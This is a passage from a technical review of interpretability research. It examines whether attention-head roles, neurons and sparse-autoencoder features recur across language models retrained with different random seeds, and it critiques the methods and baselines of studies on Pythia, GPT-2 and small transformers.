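Van der Wal and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal vectors for seven tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, grammatical structure and sentiment. At every model size, the probes began to improve around step 1,000, did so quickly until step 10,000, and then mostly levelled off. The curves for different seeds lie close together. The curves for different model sizes have much the same shape, with an average correlation of 0.99 for probe accuracy.

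PolyPythias concludes that representations remain similar across seeds, but one of its measures only compares checkpoints within the same run. This measure is the angle between the subspaces that a probe uses at two successive checkpoints. It rises until step 1,000, stays high until step 10,000, and then declines to about 20°. The small final angle means that each run has stopped changing much, not that different runs use the same directions. Probes on the MultiBERTs found nearly unrelated directions in different runs. PolyPythias does show that information about grammar and meaning becomes available on a similar schedule in each run.

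This timing may partly reflect the training settings. The learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, starts small, increases during a warm-up period, and then decreases. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the angle roughly follows the learning rate, peaking at the end of the warm-up, around step 2,000. Fehlauer and colleagues also warn that the warm-up may affect the early phases they describe. Because all the seeds share the same learning-rate schedule, it could help synchronise events, including the formation of attention heads, that would otherwise happen at different steps.

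### Two runs that went wrong

Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model are outliers among the fifty runs. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) also identifies these two runs as outliers, by comparing final predictions. The predictions of seeds 3 and 4 differ from those of the other seeds much more than the other seeds' predictions differ from one another.

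The weights of the two outlier runs became abnormal long before their accuracy dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 statistics for each checkpoint, such as the average size and spread of the weights, and fitted a model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs pass through the states in order. The two outliers enter the third state too early, never make the usual move to the fourth, and later return to earlier states. The method isn't much use as an early warning yet, because predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

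At most sizes, the model moves between states at nearly the same step in every run. In the 160M model, the second move comes at step 18,000, give or take 800. The 410M model is much less regular even without its two outliers, with the second move at step 35,000, give or take 24,000. The method may explain part of this, because the outliers helped determine the five states. Still, the largest model in the suite had the least regular training, so bigger models may not behave like the small ones.

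Whether to include the two outliers in the comparison of heads depends on the aim. They belong in a study of how the seed can affect training, since a bad run is one possible result, but it makes sense to leave them out of a study of models people would use, because most developers would restart such a run. A study should report which it did, as two runs out of ten can easily dominate a measure of spread.

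### Previous-token heads form at the same time in every run

Trott used the PolyPythias to study previous-token heads. The study covers the nine new seeds of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), or 36 runs. Each model read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For every head, Trott computed the score $R_h$ from the background section, the average share of attention that goes to the preceding token. The main analysis follows the highest score of any head in the model,

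$$P(t) = \max_h R_h(t),$$

where $t$ is the training step.

The results are similar across runs. In the early steps, no head attends much to the preceding token. The highest score then climbs steeply between about step 512 and step 2,000. Step 1,000, near the middle of this range, comes after about 2 billion tokens, or less than 1% of the training. A single smooth curve fitted to all the seeds and sizes together accounts for 95% of the variation in the highest score. The average correlation between the curves of two runs is 0.99 if the models are the same size and 0.95 if they are not.

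The average correlation of 0.99 suggests that the score usually rises between the same checkpoints in different runs. Any two curves that start low and end high will correlate to some extent, and Trott looked at only 16 checkpoints, 12 of them at or before step 1,000. But if the score jumped straight from zero to its final value at step 1,000 in one run and at the next checkpoint in another, the correlation between the two would be only 0.86. The 0.99 figure can't show whether the timing matches more closely than the interval between checkpoints.

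Model size has a small effect. In larger models, the rise starts slightly earlier, is steeper, and reaches a higher peak. The curves of two models of different sizes also correlate better when both models are large.

We would expect such a head to appear early and in every run, because the preceding token is probably the most useful piece of context. Once a model has learned how common each token is, it can improve a great deal by learning which tokens tend to follow which. The timing fits this explanation, since the heads form in the same period in which Fehlauer and colleagues see the models start to use context. Oddly, the models' predictions also diverge fastest in this period, so the runs seem to develop one of the basic tools for using context at about the same time but come to use context differently.

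The maximum score doesn't show how many heads perform a role, so a run with one strong previous-token head looks the same as a run with four. It also doesn't show whether the same head stays on top. If one head had the highest score at step 2,000 and another had it at step 50,000, the curve would not show the switch. With nine seeds per model size, a role that appears in all nine runs could still be missing from up to 28% of all possible runs, at the 95% confidence level.

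More importantly, Trott didn't ablate any of these heads. The study therefore shows that an attention pattern recurs in all the runs, but it can't show that the models rely on these heads or what information the heads pass on.

### The layer depends on the seed

Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location is not. The 14M model has six layers of four heads each, and at the end of training its strongest previous-token heads are usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. Larger models vary too, and no single depth holds for all sizes. However, the strongest heads tend to be in the middle layers, and heads in later layers attend less to the preceding token on average.

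The finding about where heads form is also less robust than the finding about when they form. When Trott scored the heads in other ways, such as dividing a token's attention to the preceding token by its attention to itself, the timing stayed the same but the heads' positions changed. Comparing only the strongest head in each run can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose one run has a head that scores 0.80 in layer 3 and another head that scores 0.78 in layer 4, and a second run has the two scores reversed. The strongest head has moved by a layer, although the models are almost identical. Counting the heads above some threshold in each layer would be more informative.

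Trott suggests that training may have several "attractors", or stable arrangements, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. This is plausible for a head that simply attends to the preceding token, since that doesn't require a particular depth. Layers 3 and 4 are both early enough for later layers to use the head's output. Once one head has started to do this well, a second would help less, so a small early advantage could determine where the head forms. But the study records where the heads end up, not how they got there, so this explanation is a guess.

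### Heads that help with ambiguous words

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads with a more specific job, helping a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. "Lamb" is an animal in "the friendly lamb" and a meat in "the marinated lamb", and the model has to use the adjective to tell which. Unlike Trott's study, this one includes ablations, though not on every seed.

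Rivière and Trott used 504 pairs of sentences that contain the same ambiguous noun, along with human ratings of how closely related the noun's two meanings are. For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's vectors for the noun in the two sentences. If the model separates the meanings as people do, this distance should be larger when people judge the meanings to be less related. They scored each model by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the human ratings that these distances explain. The original 14M model reached only 0.15 and the 410M model reached 0.52, compared with 0.64 for agreement between people.

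In the original 14M model, performance jumped at steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then hardly improved. Two heads in layer 3, which Rivière and Trott label (3,1) and (3,2) by layer and head number, changed along with performance. By the end of training, 76% of head (3,2)'s attention from the ambiguous noun went to the adjective.

The adjective always comes right before the noun, so a previous-token head would attend to it regardless of meaning. Rivière and Trott therefore put extra words in between, as in "the friendly sort of lamb". Head (3,1) still attended to "friendly", but head (3,2) now attended mainly to "of". So head (3,2) seems to be largely a previous-token head, although in the original sentences it attended somewhat more to the adjectives than to preceding tokens in general. When a verb or another noun, rather than an adjective, indicated the meaning, mostly different heads attended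 to it. The 14M model thus has no general head for resolving ambiguity. The 410M model has several heads that passed all these tests reasonably well.

To see whether the model relies on the two heads, Rivière and Trott set their query and key matrices to zero. This leaves the value and output matrices in place, but where the head attends no longer depends on what the tokens are. They did the same to the other two heads in layer 3 for comparison. Averaged over training, disabling the heads they had identified lowered $R^2$ by 0.03 more than disabling the others did, which is about a fifth of the 0.15 that the intact model reaches. In the 410M model the effect was around 0.001 and disappeared in the best layer, perhaps because many of the model's 384 heads can do the same job.

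These experiments used the original runs. Rivière and Trott then repeated the first part of the analysis, without the extra words or the ablations, on the nine other seeds of the 14M model, at all 154 checkpoints. In every run, $R^2$ changed sharply at similar checkpoints, although the final values differed. Attention to the adjective also rose at about the same time, with the largest increase between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

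Rivière and Trott also tested whether each run had learned that adjectives come before nouns, by comparing the probabilities of phrases like "wooden beam" and "beam wooden". This ability, too, improved abruptly, at step 512, 1,000 or 2,000, depending on the seed. It predicted performance on ambiguous words better than the training step did, so the two abilities seem to develop together.

It is quite possible that this study and Trott's found the same heads, rather than two separate head roles that each form at a fixed time but in a variable place. Both studies used the same models and seeds, and the heads are in the same two layers. The check on the nine seeds used the original sentences, in which the adjective always comes immediately before the noun, so any strong previous-token head would score highly. Adding the extra words to the sentences for all nine seeds would show which heads still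 attend to the adjective.

In all nine runs, the strongest head is in layer 3 or 4. If each run placed its strongest head in one of the six layers at random, all nine would fall in the same two neighbouring layers only about once in 4,000 attempts. Something about the architecture or the training confines these heads to the middle of the network, and the seed determines which of the two layers the strongest one is in. Whether strong universality appears to hold therefore depends on how precisely the location is described, since the claim that the head is in layer 3 would fail in about half of the runs.

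### Roles can also move within a single run

A role can also move from one head to another during a single training run. Rivière and Trott saw a hint of this in the 14M model, where disabling head (3,1) did more damage early in training and disabling head (3,2) did more damage later. They call this "passing the baton".

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had already found larger changes of this kind in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, which followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied one run of each size and compared checkpoints within and across sizes, so their results show how circuits vary with training time and model size, but not with seed.

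One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. In the finished 160M model, the circuit for this task works roughly as follows:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, pass this information on, which steers later heads away from "John".
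3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its probability. Meanwhile, copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

Tigges and colleagues found that the heads in these roles changed during training. Head (4,6) of the 160M model became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. (They count layers and heads from zero, unlike Rivière and Trott.) The same happened in a task that depends on successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The model's main successor head, (5,9), lost this role towards the end of training, just as head (11,0), six layers later, became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable.

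To check whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they measured how much of each step the known types of head accounted for. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads of each type again by their behaviour and their effect on the answer. For example, they then replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with what those heads produce for a sentence with the names changed, and let this change reach the answer only through the name-mover heads. They divided the effect on the answer by the effect of making the same replacement in all the heads that feed into the name-mover heads. A share near 100% means that the S-inhibition heads account for nearly all of the effect at this step.

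The shares changed little once the circuit had formed, staying above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer and generally above 50% for the other steps. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm stays the same while the individual heads that carry it out change. This seems right for the main steps, but a share of 50% leaves half of the effect to heads that they couldn't classify, and these could change without anyone noticing. The algorithm also differs slightly between model sizes, since the larger models used duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the same token, and the 160M model did not.

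*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, discusses the study by Tigges and colleagues alongside that of Rivière and Trott. In both, the general mechanism is more stable than the parts that carry it out. *Position* argues that a statement about a specific neuron in a specific layer is therefore at the wrong level, because it describes an accident of one model. This reading is reasonable, but neither study tests whether a circuit with several steps is the same in models with different seeds. Tigges and colleagues show that a whole circuit keeps its main steps while its heads change, but only within single runs. Rivière and Trott compare ten runs, but the only thing they follow in all of them is attention to a neighbouring word.

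The changes within a run also complicate comparisons between runs. Suppose two finished models have their successor heads in different layers. The seed may have led them to different arrangements, or both may be going through the same sequence of changes, with one slightly ahead. Researchers can't tell which from the final checkpoints alone, but they could by comparing the runs throughout training. The mislabelled 160M runs might still be useful here, because they repeat the original run. If their heads still ended up in different layers, then much of the variation in head location that researchers attribute to the seed could come from disturbances far smaller than a new set of starting weights.

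## GPT-style models retrained up to fifty times: matching every head across runs

The Pythia studies followed head roles that the researchers had chosen in advance. Bali and colleagues instead measured how closely every head in a model resembles the heads of other runs, whatever its role. This method can show how much of a model's attention recurs after retraining, but not which roles the recurring heads have.

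Bali and colleagues trained GPT-style models, which predict each token from the ones before it, in 26 configurations. The smaller models have 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer. Half of them have only attention heads, without the layers of neurons, called MLP layers, that transformers normally also have. They trained each version with two rules for updating the weights, Adam and AdamW, which makes 24 configurations. The other two are GPT-2 small trained with each rule.

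| Model | Heads per layer | Runs per configuration | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 or 8 layers | 8 or 16 | 50 | 2 billion tokens of C4 (web pages) |
| 12 layers (GPT-2 small) | 12 | 5 | 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText |

That adds up to 1,210 runs of models with 7 million to 124 million parameters. Bali and colleagues compared the models' heads using 100 prompts written by ChatGPT. They had asked it for unfinished texts of 15 to 80 tokens, including stories, recipes, contracts and code.

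### The head stability score

The head stability score describes the heads of one run, called the anchor. For a head $i$ in the anchor, the calculation has four steps:

1. Pick another run $n$ and a head $j$ in the same layer of that run. Give both models the same prompt $p$, write out each head's attention pattern as one long list of numbers, $A_i(p)$ and $B_j(p)$, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists:

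$$s_{ij}(p) = \frac{A_i(p)\cdot B_j(p)}{\|A_i(p)\|\,\|B_j(p)\|}$$

2. Average this over all the prompts in the set $P$:

$$\bar{s}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} s_{ij}(p)$$

3. Do the same for every head in that layer of run $n$, and keep the best result:

$$m_i(n) = \max_j \bar{s}_{ij}$$

4. Repeat this for each of the other $N-1$ runs and take the average:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n} m_i(n)$$

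A score of 1 means every other run has a head with the same attention pattern. If two heads each attend to a single token at every position, their similarity is the share of positions where they attend to the same token.

As an example, suppose a layer has two heads, A and B, and the same layer in a second run has the candidates C and D. The average similarities (invented here) are:

| | Candidate C | Candidate D |
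|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Head B | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Head A's best match is C, with a score of 0.90. Head B's best match is also C, with a score of 0.80, so neither head is matched to D. If the best matches in a third run score 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, then A's stability score is 0.80 and B's is 0.70.

Bali and colleagues point out that this method needs no one-to-one pairing of heads. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) does pair heads one-to-one, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. In the example, it would pair A with C and B with D, because 0.90 + 0.70 is more than 0.60 + 0.80. B's similarity to the second run would then fall from 0.80 to 0.70. The best-match score is reasonable for checking whether a pattern exists at all in the other run, but like Trott's maximum score, it can't show how many heads share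 a pattern.

The choice of cosine similarity probably matters less. When *Functional Equivalence in Attention* compared ways of measuring the distance between heads, cosine distance and three other simple measures gave much the same results.

### The middle layers are the least stable

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, trained with Adam, the average score falls from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rises again in the last layers. Bali and colleagues found a similar dip in their other deep models. In those with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer is between 40% and 80% of the way through the network.

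The gap between the most and least stable layers is wider in deeper models. The models with 2 to 8 layers can be compared fairly because they share training text and settings. GPT-2 small is harder to compare with them because it is also wider, was trained on 4.5 times as much text from a different source, and has only five runs.

A head could also look unstable because it sits in a neighbouring layer in another run, as Trott found for some previous-token heads in Pythia. To check this, Bali and colleagues repeated the matching with candidates from every layer. The scores rose only slightly, and most heads still found their best match at the same depth. Matches for the middle layers were more spread across neighbouring layers, so differences in layer may explain some of the dip, but probably not most of it.

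Each of these curves uses a single anchor run, which is part of all 49 comparisons behind each score. If that run were unusual, like the two outliers among the Pythia models, every comparison would be affected. Using each run as the anchor in turn would show how much this matters, and it wouldn't require any more training.

### What would unrelated heads score?

Bali and colleagues don't report what heads with nothing in common would score, so it is unclear whether 0.70 means "70% the same".

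Part of the problem is that keeping only the best match inflates the similarity score, and the bias grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best match would then average 0.64 with 8 candidates, 0.68 with 16, and 0.73 with 64. Bali and colleagues attribute the slightly higher scores they get when searching all layers to the larger number of candidates. But the bias also applies within a layer, and might be why models with 16 heads per layer have a somewhat smaller gap between their most and least stable layers than models with 8.

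The baseline also depends on how widely the heads spread their attention. Two heads that both attend evenly to all earlier tokens have a similarity of 1, though neither has learned anything. Untrained heads come fairly close to this. A rough calculation from the starting weights in Bali and colleagues' configuration files gives an average similarity of about 0.8 between two untrained heads in the first layer, before picking the best match, which is higher than layer 5 scores after training. Trained heads often focus on a few tokens, and focused patterns overlap much less by chance, so the lower score doesn't mean that training made the heads in layer 5 less alike in any interesting sense. The same score can therefore be unimpressive in one layer and remarkable in another.

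Bali and colleagues also measured how similar each head is to the other heads in its layer. They found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle are more distinct. If all eight heads in layer 1 have nearly the same pattern in every run, each will have an excellent match in the other runs, whereas a middle-layer head with an unusual pattern has only one or two possible matches. This result also suggests that stability could dip in the middle layers partly because the heads there are less redundant.

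In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose a correction for the same problem in comparisons of whole layers, where researchers often report the best match among many pairs of layers. They shuffle the data so that the inputs to the two models no longer correspond, search for the best match again, and repeat this many times. They count a score as evidence of similarity only if it is higher than nearly all of the shuffled scores.

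For attention heads, one could compare a head's pattern on one prompt with the candidates' patterns on a different prompt of the same length. This would work for heads that respond to content, such as induction heads. But a previous-token head has the same pattern on every prompt, so its similarity score would be just as high after shuffling, and one would wrongly dismiss a role that recurs in every run. A second baseline would help, such as the head's average similarity to the candidates it did not match.

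### Attention to the first token

Many heads in GPT-style models give much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports sinks even in the 14M Pythia model. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, 77% of heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. With random tokens as input, the figure was still 70%.

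Such heads look alike even if they do different things. Suppose two heads each give 80% of their attention to the first token and the remaining 20% to one other token, always a different token for each head. Their cosine similarity is about 0.94, because squaring makes the large shares count much more than the small ones.

The small shares of attention that heads give to tokens other than the first may be the ones that matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) measured the vector that heads in GPT-2 medium add to the residual stream when they attend to the first token. For the median head, this vector was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A head can therefore add almost nothing by attending to the first token, and its effect otherwise depends on where its remaining attention goes.

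Bali and colleagues don't control for this. One could drop the first column of every attention pattern, rescale each row to sum to one, and recompute the scores. They released their models' weights, so other researchers could do this without training anything.

The first token may also help explain why stability depends on prompt length. Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, especially in the middle layers. They suggest that interactions between tokens can vary more in longer prompts.

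Similarity should fall on longer prompts for a simpler reason. At the first position, a head can only attend to the first token, so all heads agree there. A perfect previous-token head and a head that always attends to the first token agree only at positions 1 and 2, so their similarity on a prompt of $n$ tokens is $2/n$. That is 0.40 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50, although neither head has changed its role. Gu and colleagues also found that fewer heads count as attention sinks when the text is longer, which would lower the similarity further. If these effects explain the fall, short prompts inflate the scores of heads that have no true counterpart, and the lower scores on long prompts are more accurate.

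### Large query weights and weight decay

To find out what makes some layers less stable than others, Bali and colleagues compared each layer's stability with the average size of its query matrices. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In the 18 configurations with at least four layers, the correlation is always negative, with a median of −0.69 and a range from −0.03 to −0.96. (They also list correlations for the 2-layer models, but these are all exactly 1 or −1, as any correlation between two points must be.)

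The correlation's consistent sign is more convincing than the individual coefficients. In a 4-layer model, the correlation is computed from only four points, and only one of the eight 4-layer configurations reaches the usual significance threshold. Stability and query size could also both depend on depth without either affecting the other. Any direct link may come from how stability is measured. Larger queries widen the differences between attention scores, so heads focus on fewer tokens, and focused patterns are less similar by chance.

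Bali and colleagues drew a different conclusion. If large weights cause instability, they reasoned, then limiting the weights should make heads more stable. AdamW does this through weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If $u_t$ is the update that Adam would make, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,u_t - \eta\lambda\,w_t .$$

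Plain Adam lacks the last term. With $\lambda = 0.1$, AdamW clearly raised stability in the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP layers, and it narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers. The gains were small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP layers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, hardly changed. The heads also produced smaller vectors, as one would expect if weight decay works by limiting size.

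This is probably the most useful result in the paper, because it suggests that developers could make their models easier to compare with almost no extra effort. The evidence is better for the smaller models, where only the weight decay differed, than for GPT-2 small. The configuration files show that the AdamW runs of GPT-2 small also had twice the learning rate of the Adam runs (0.0001 instead of 0.00005), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of weight decay.

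Even in the smaller models, it isn't clear why weight decay helps. AdamW might have made the heads look more alike by drawing more of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Gu and colleagues trained models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings, and found sinks in 15.2% of heads without weight decay, 18.2% at a strength of 0.1 and 41.1% at 0.5. Lower learning rates made sinks weaker. A strength of 0.1 seems to have little effect here, but the total shrinkage also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and by that measure Bali and colleagues applied roughly ten times as much.

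Another possibility is that weight decay erases the starting weights. With plain Adam, a finished weight still contains its random starting value, plus all the updates. Bali and colleagues trained the smaller models on five sequences of up to 1,024 tokens per step, which comes to around 390,000 steps. AdamW removes a hundred-thousandth of each weight per step, so only about 2% of the starting value would be left by the end. If leftover random weights add noise to the attention patterns, AdamW would remove most of that noise, and heads in different runs would become more similar for a reason that has little to do with the size of the weights.

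### Are unstable heads more important?

Similar attention patterns don't prove that two heads have the same function. Two further experiments by Bali and colleagues come closest to studying function, but neither tests whether matched heads do the same job.

One analysis described each head by how its output differs between prompts, and plotted heads from many runs and configurations on a single map. Heads at a similar relative depth ended up close together. The map is based on the heads' outputs, but it shows only that depth and behaviour are related. A head could be near many others on the map without being interchangeable with any of them.

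In the other, they ablated each head of the anchor, measured how much perplexity rose on the 100 prompts, and correlated this rise with the heads' stability, separately for each layer. The correlations are small and noisy but tend to become more negative in later layers. Bali and colleagues conclude that unstable heads matter more for the model's performance in later layers than in earlier ones. In their lay summary for ICML, they limit the claim to "some deeper layers".

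This would be a problem for interpretability if it held up, because the heads most worth explaining would be the hardest to find again in another run. But the evidence is weak. In a layer with eight heads, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant, and small correlations would be expected even if there were no relationship.

Redundancy alone could also produce a negative correlation. If three heads in a layer do much the same thing, ablating one does little damage because the other two remain, and all three are easy to match in another run. A head with a unique pattern is harder to match and harder to replace. To test whether two matched heads have the same function, one could ablate each in its own model and check whether both models' predictions get worse on the same tokens.

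### Is the residual stream more stable than the heads?

Models from different runs predict text about equally well, even though their attention heads differ so much. Bali and colleagues suggest that this is because the heads' combined output varies less than the individual heads do. They compared the residual stream in pairs of runs, just after each attention layer had added its output, and report that it is consistently more stable than the heads.

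They couldn't use cosine similarity here, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the inputs relate to one another in each model. Let $K$ be a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs in the first model, and $L$ the same table for the second. After centering both tables, which removes their averages,

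$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|} .$$

This is a cosine similarity between the two tables. Rotating the residual stream of either model doesn't affect it.

A CKA of 0.9 and a head stability of 0.7 are on different scales, however, so the first isn't necessarily the better result. Gröger and colleagues also show that CKA is well above zero for unrelated data when the vectors have many entries and there are few inputs. For example, two unrelated sets of 100 random vectors with 512 entries each would have a CKA of about 0.84, if the similarities in the tables are dot products. Bali and colleagues used 100 prompts, and their smaller models have vectors of this length.

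The baseline for real models is probably lower. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the baseline depends on a layer's effective dimension, which is the number of directions in which its vectors vary substantially. In language models, this is often much smaller than the number of entries in each vector. The same paper notes that a corrected version of CKA has a baseline of zero. Bali and colleagues warn that CKA can mislead, but the risk they discuss is that it underestimates similarity.

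The residual stream is likely to be fairly similar between runs because it carries information about the current token from the start, whatever the heads do, and the last layer has to support nearly the same predictions in every run. A fairer test would apply the corrected CKA to both the residual stream and the outputs of individual heads.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) offers some independent support for the idea that the overall organisation is more stable than its parts. It maps how tokens affect the heads of a small language model during training. The maps for four seeds have the same large-scale shape but differ in detail. The paper examines only one seed closely, so it doesn't establish what causes the differences.

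### Few neurons have counterparts in other runs

Neurons, the units of the MLP layers, are an interesting comparison with heads because they are simpler. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from a token's vector and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore compare two neurons by correlating their activations over a large amount of text.

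Gurnee and colleagues did this in 2024 with five seeds of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, on 100 million tokens. Unlike Bali and colleagues, they included a chance baseline. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model $m$. They then replaced each layer of that model with random mixtures of its neurons and searched for the best match again. The excess correlation is the difference, averaged over the other four models:

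$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{\,m}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a random mixture. Both terms use the best of the same number of candidates, so the subtraction removes much of the inflation from choosing the best match.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) met that threshold, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. They admit that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. These percentages can't be compared with a head stability of 0.70, because that figure is an average without a threshold or a baseline.

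The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to a particular word, to the previous token or to medical texts, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. Universal neurons also tended to match neurons at a similar depth in other runs, as attention heads do.

In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens become more common from about the middle of the network onwards. Close to the end, the balance shifts suddenly to neurons that lower such probabilities. This looks like weak universality, since neurons with the same roles appear at similar depths in every run, even though most individual neurons differ.

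Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the neurons of the five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons grew from 4.74% a quarter of the way through to 5.71% at three quarters. The share depends heavily on the definition, since lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the later figure to 11.33%. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. That rate was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. This loosely resembles the less stable heads in the middle layers of Bali and colleagues' models, though it concerns change over time rather than differences between runs.

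Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while ablating all the others had little effect. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 small barely needs about 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. The result would make more sense if they ablated far fewer of the other neurons than the description suggests.

### Features have the same problem one level up

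A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers increasingly study features instead. Features are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors from a few directions in a long list. Autoencoder training also depends on a random seed, so features may not be a better basis than neurons for comparing two runs.

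*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same model and found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features were each other's closest match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. As with circuit discovery, a comparison between two models could therefore find large differences that come entirely from the method.

The autoencoders agree more than these percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the features that recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and predict the next token. The other features have little effect on their own and tend to lie in the same small subspaces each time, so different autoencoders seem to divide the same information differently.

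*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ran a similar test on transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a much larger set of features. In most of the configurations tested, more than half of the features that recurred between two transcoder seeds were neurons of the original layer. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 that recurred, while the layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. The original neurons may therefore be as good a starting point as transcoder features for comparing separately trained models.

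## Induction heads in small transformers: what recurs in every run and how many heads share the work

Measures that cover every head or neuron can show how much of a model recurs after retraining, but not whether a particular circuit does. Induction heads are a good case to study because a simple test can detect them and researchers understand the two-head circuit behind them.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 models with between 1 and 40 layers. They tested each head on repeated sequences of random tokens, checking where it attended and whether it made the right token more probable. Every model with more than one layer developed induction heads, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, with the gap in loss between the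 50th and the 500th token of a text growing from less than 0.15 to about 0.4.

One-layer models showed neither change. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the preceding token's key, one-layer models also learned to use earlier text. This suggests that the unmodified one-layer models lacked information about the preceding token, which a previous-token head normally supplies.

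Induction heads recur across architectures. Models of different sizes can't have the same starting weights, so these heads don't depend on one particular set of them. But Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and all models that used the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. If one model had three induction heads and a larger one had six, the difference could come from the size or from the seed. Only retraining the same model with different seeds can show how much the number of heads varies by chance.

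We know more about the timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads emerge after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

training steps, where $B$ is the number of sequences per step and $C$ is the number of tokens per sequence. Model size made no difference. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for example, the formula gives about 2,800 steps.

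Aoyama and colleagues then trained models with three seeds for each of six combinations of $B$ and $C$. The average emergence point ranged from about 810 to 20,300 steps across the combinations, but the standard deviation between seeds was only 2% to 16%. That variation is smaller than the spacing between checkpoints, so the runs agree about as closely as the method can detect. *Embryology of a Language Model* also describes the curves for induction patterns in one layer's heads as highly regular across seeds. However, Aoyama and colleagues tracked only the best induction head in each model, so their result doesn't show how many other induction heads form or when.

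### A task that one induction head can solve

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a model small enough to examine head by head. Each training sequence has five items: two pictures of different handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then one of the two characters again. The model has to label the last picture. There are 50 characters and five labels, and each sequence pairs them at random, so the model can't succeed by memorising the pairings.

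The model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. It can solve the task with the usual circuit of a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second, which finds the label that followed the matching picture.

At first, the model learned only that the answer is one of the two labels in the sequence, and its accuracy stayed at 50%. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99%, and the model also did well on characters it had never seen.

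Singh and colleagues measured each second-layer head's induction strength, which is its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads developed some induction behaviour. The strongest, Head 3, was also the first to develop it. They then switched off different sets of second-layer heads in the finished model:

| Second-layer heads left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
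| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except Head 3 | About 98% |
| Only Head 3 | About 98% |
| Only Head 2 | 75% |
| Only Head 5 | 65% |

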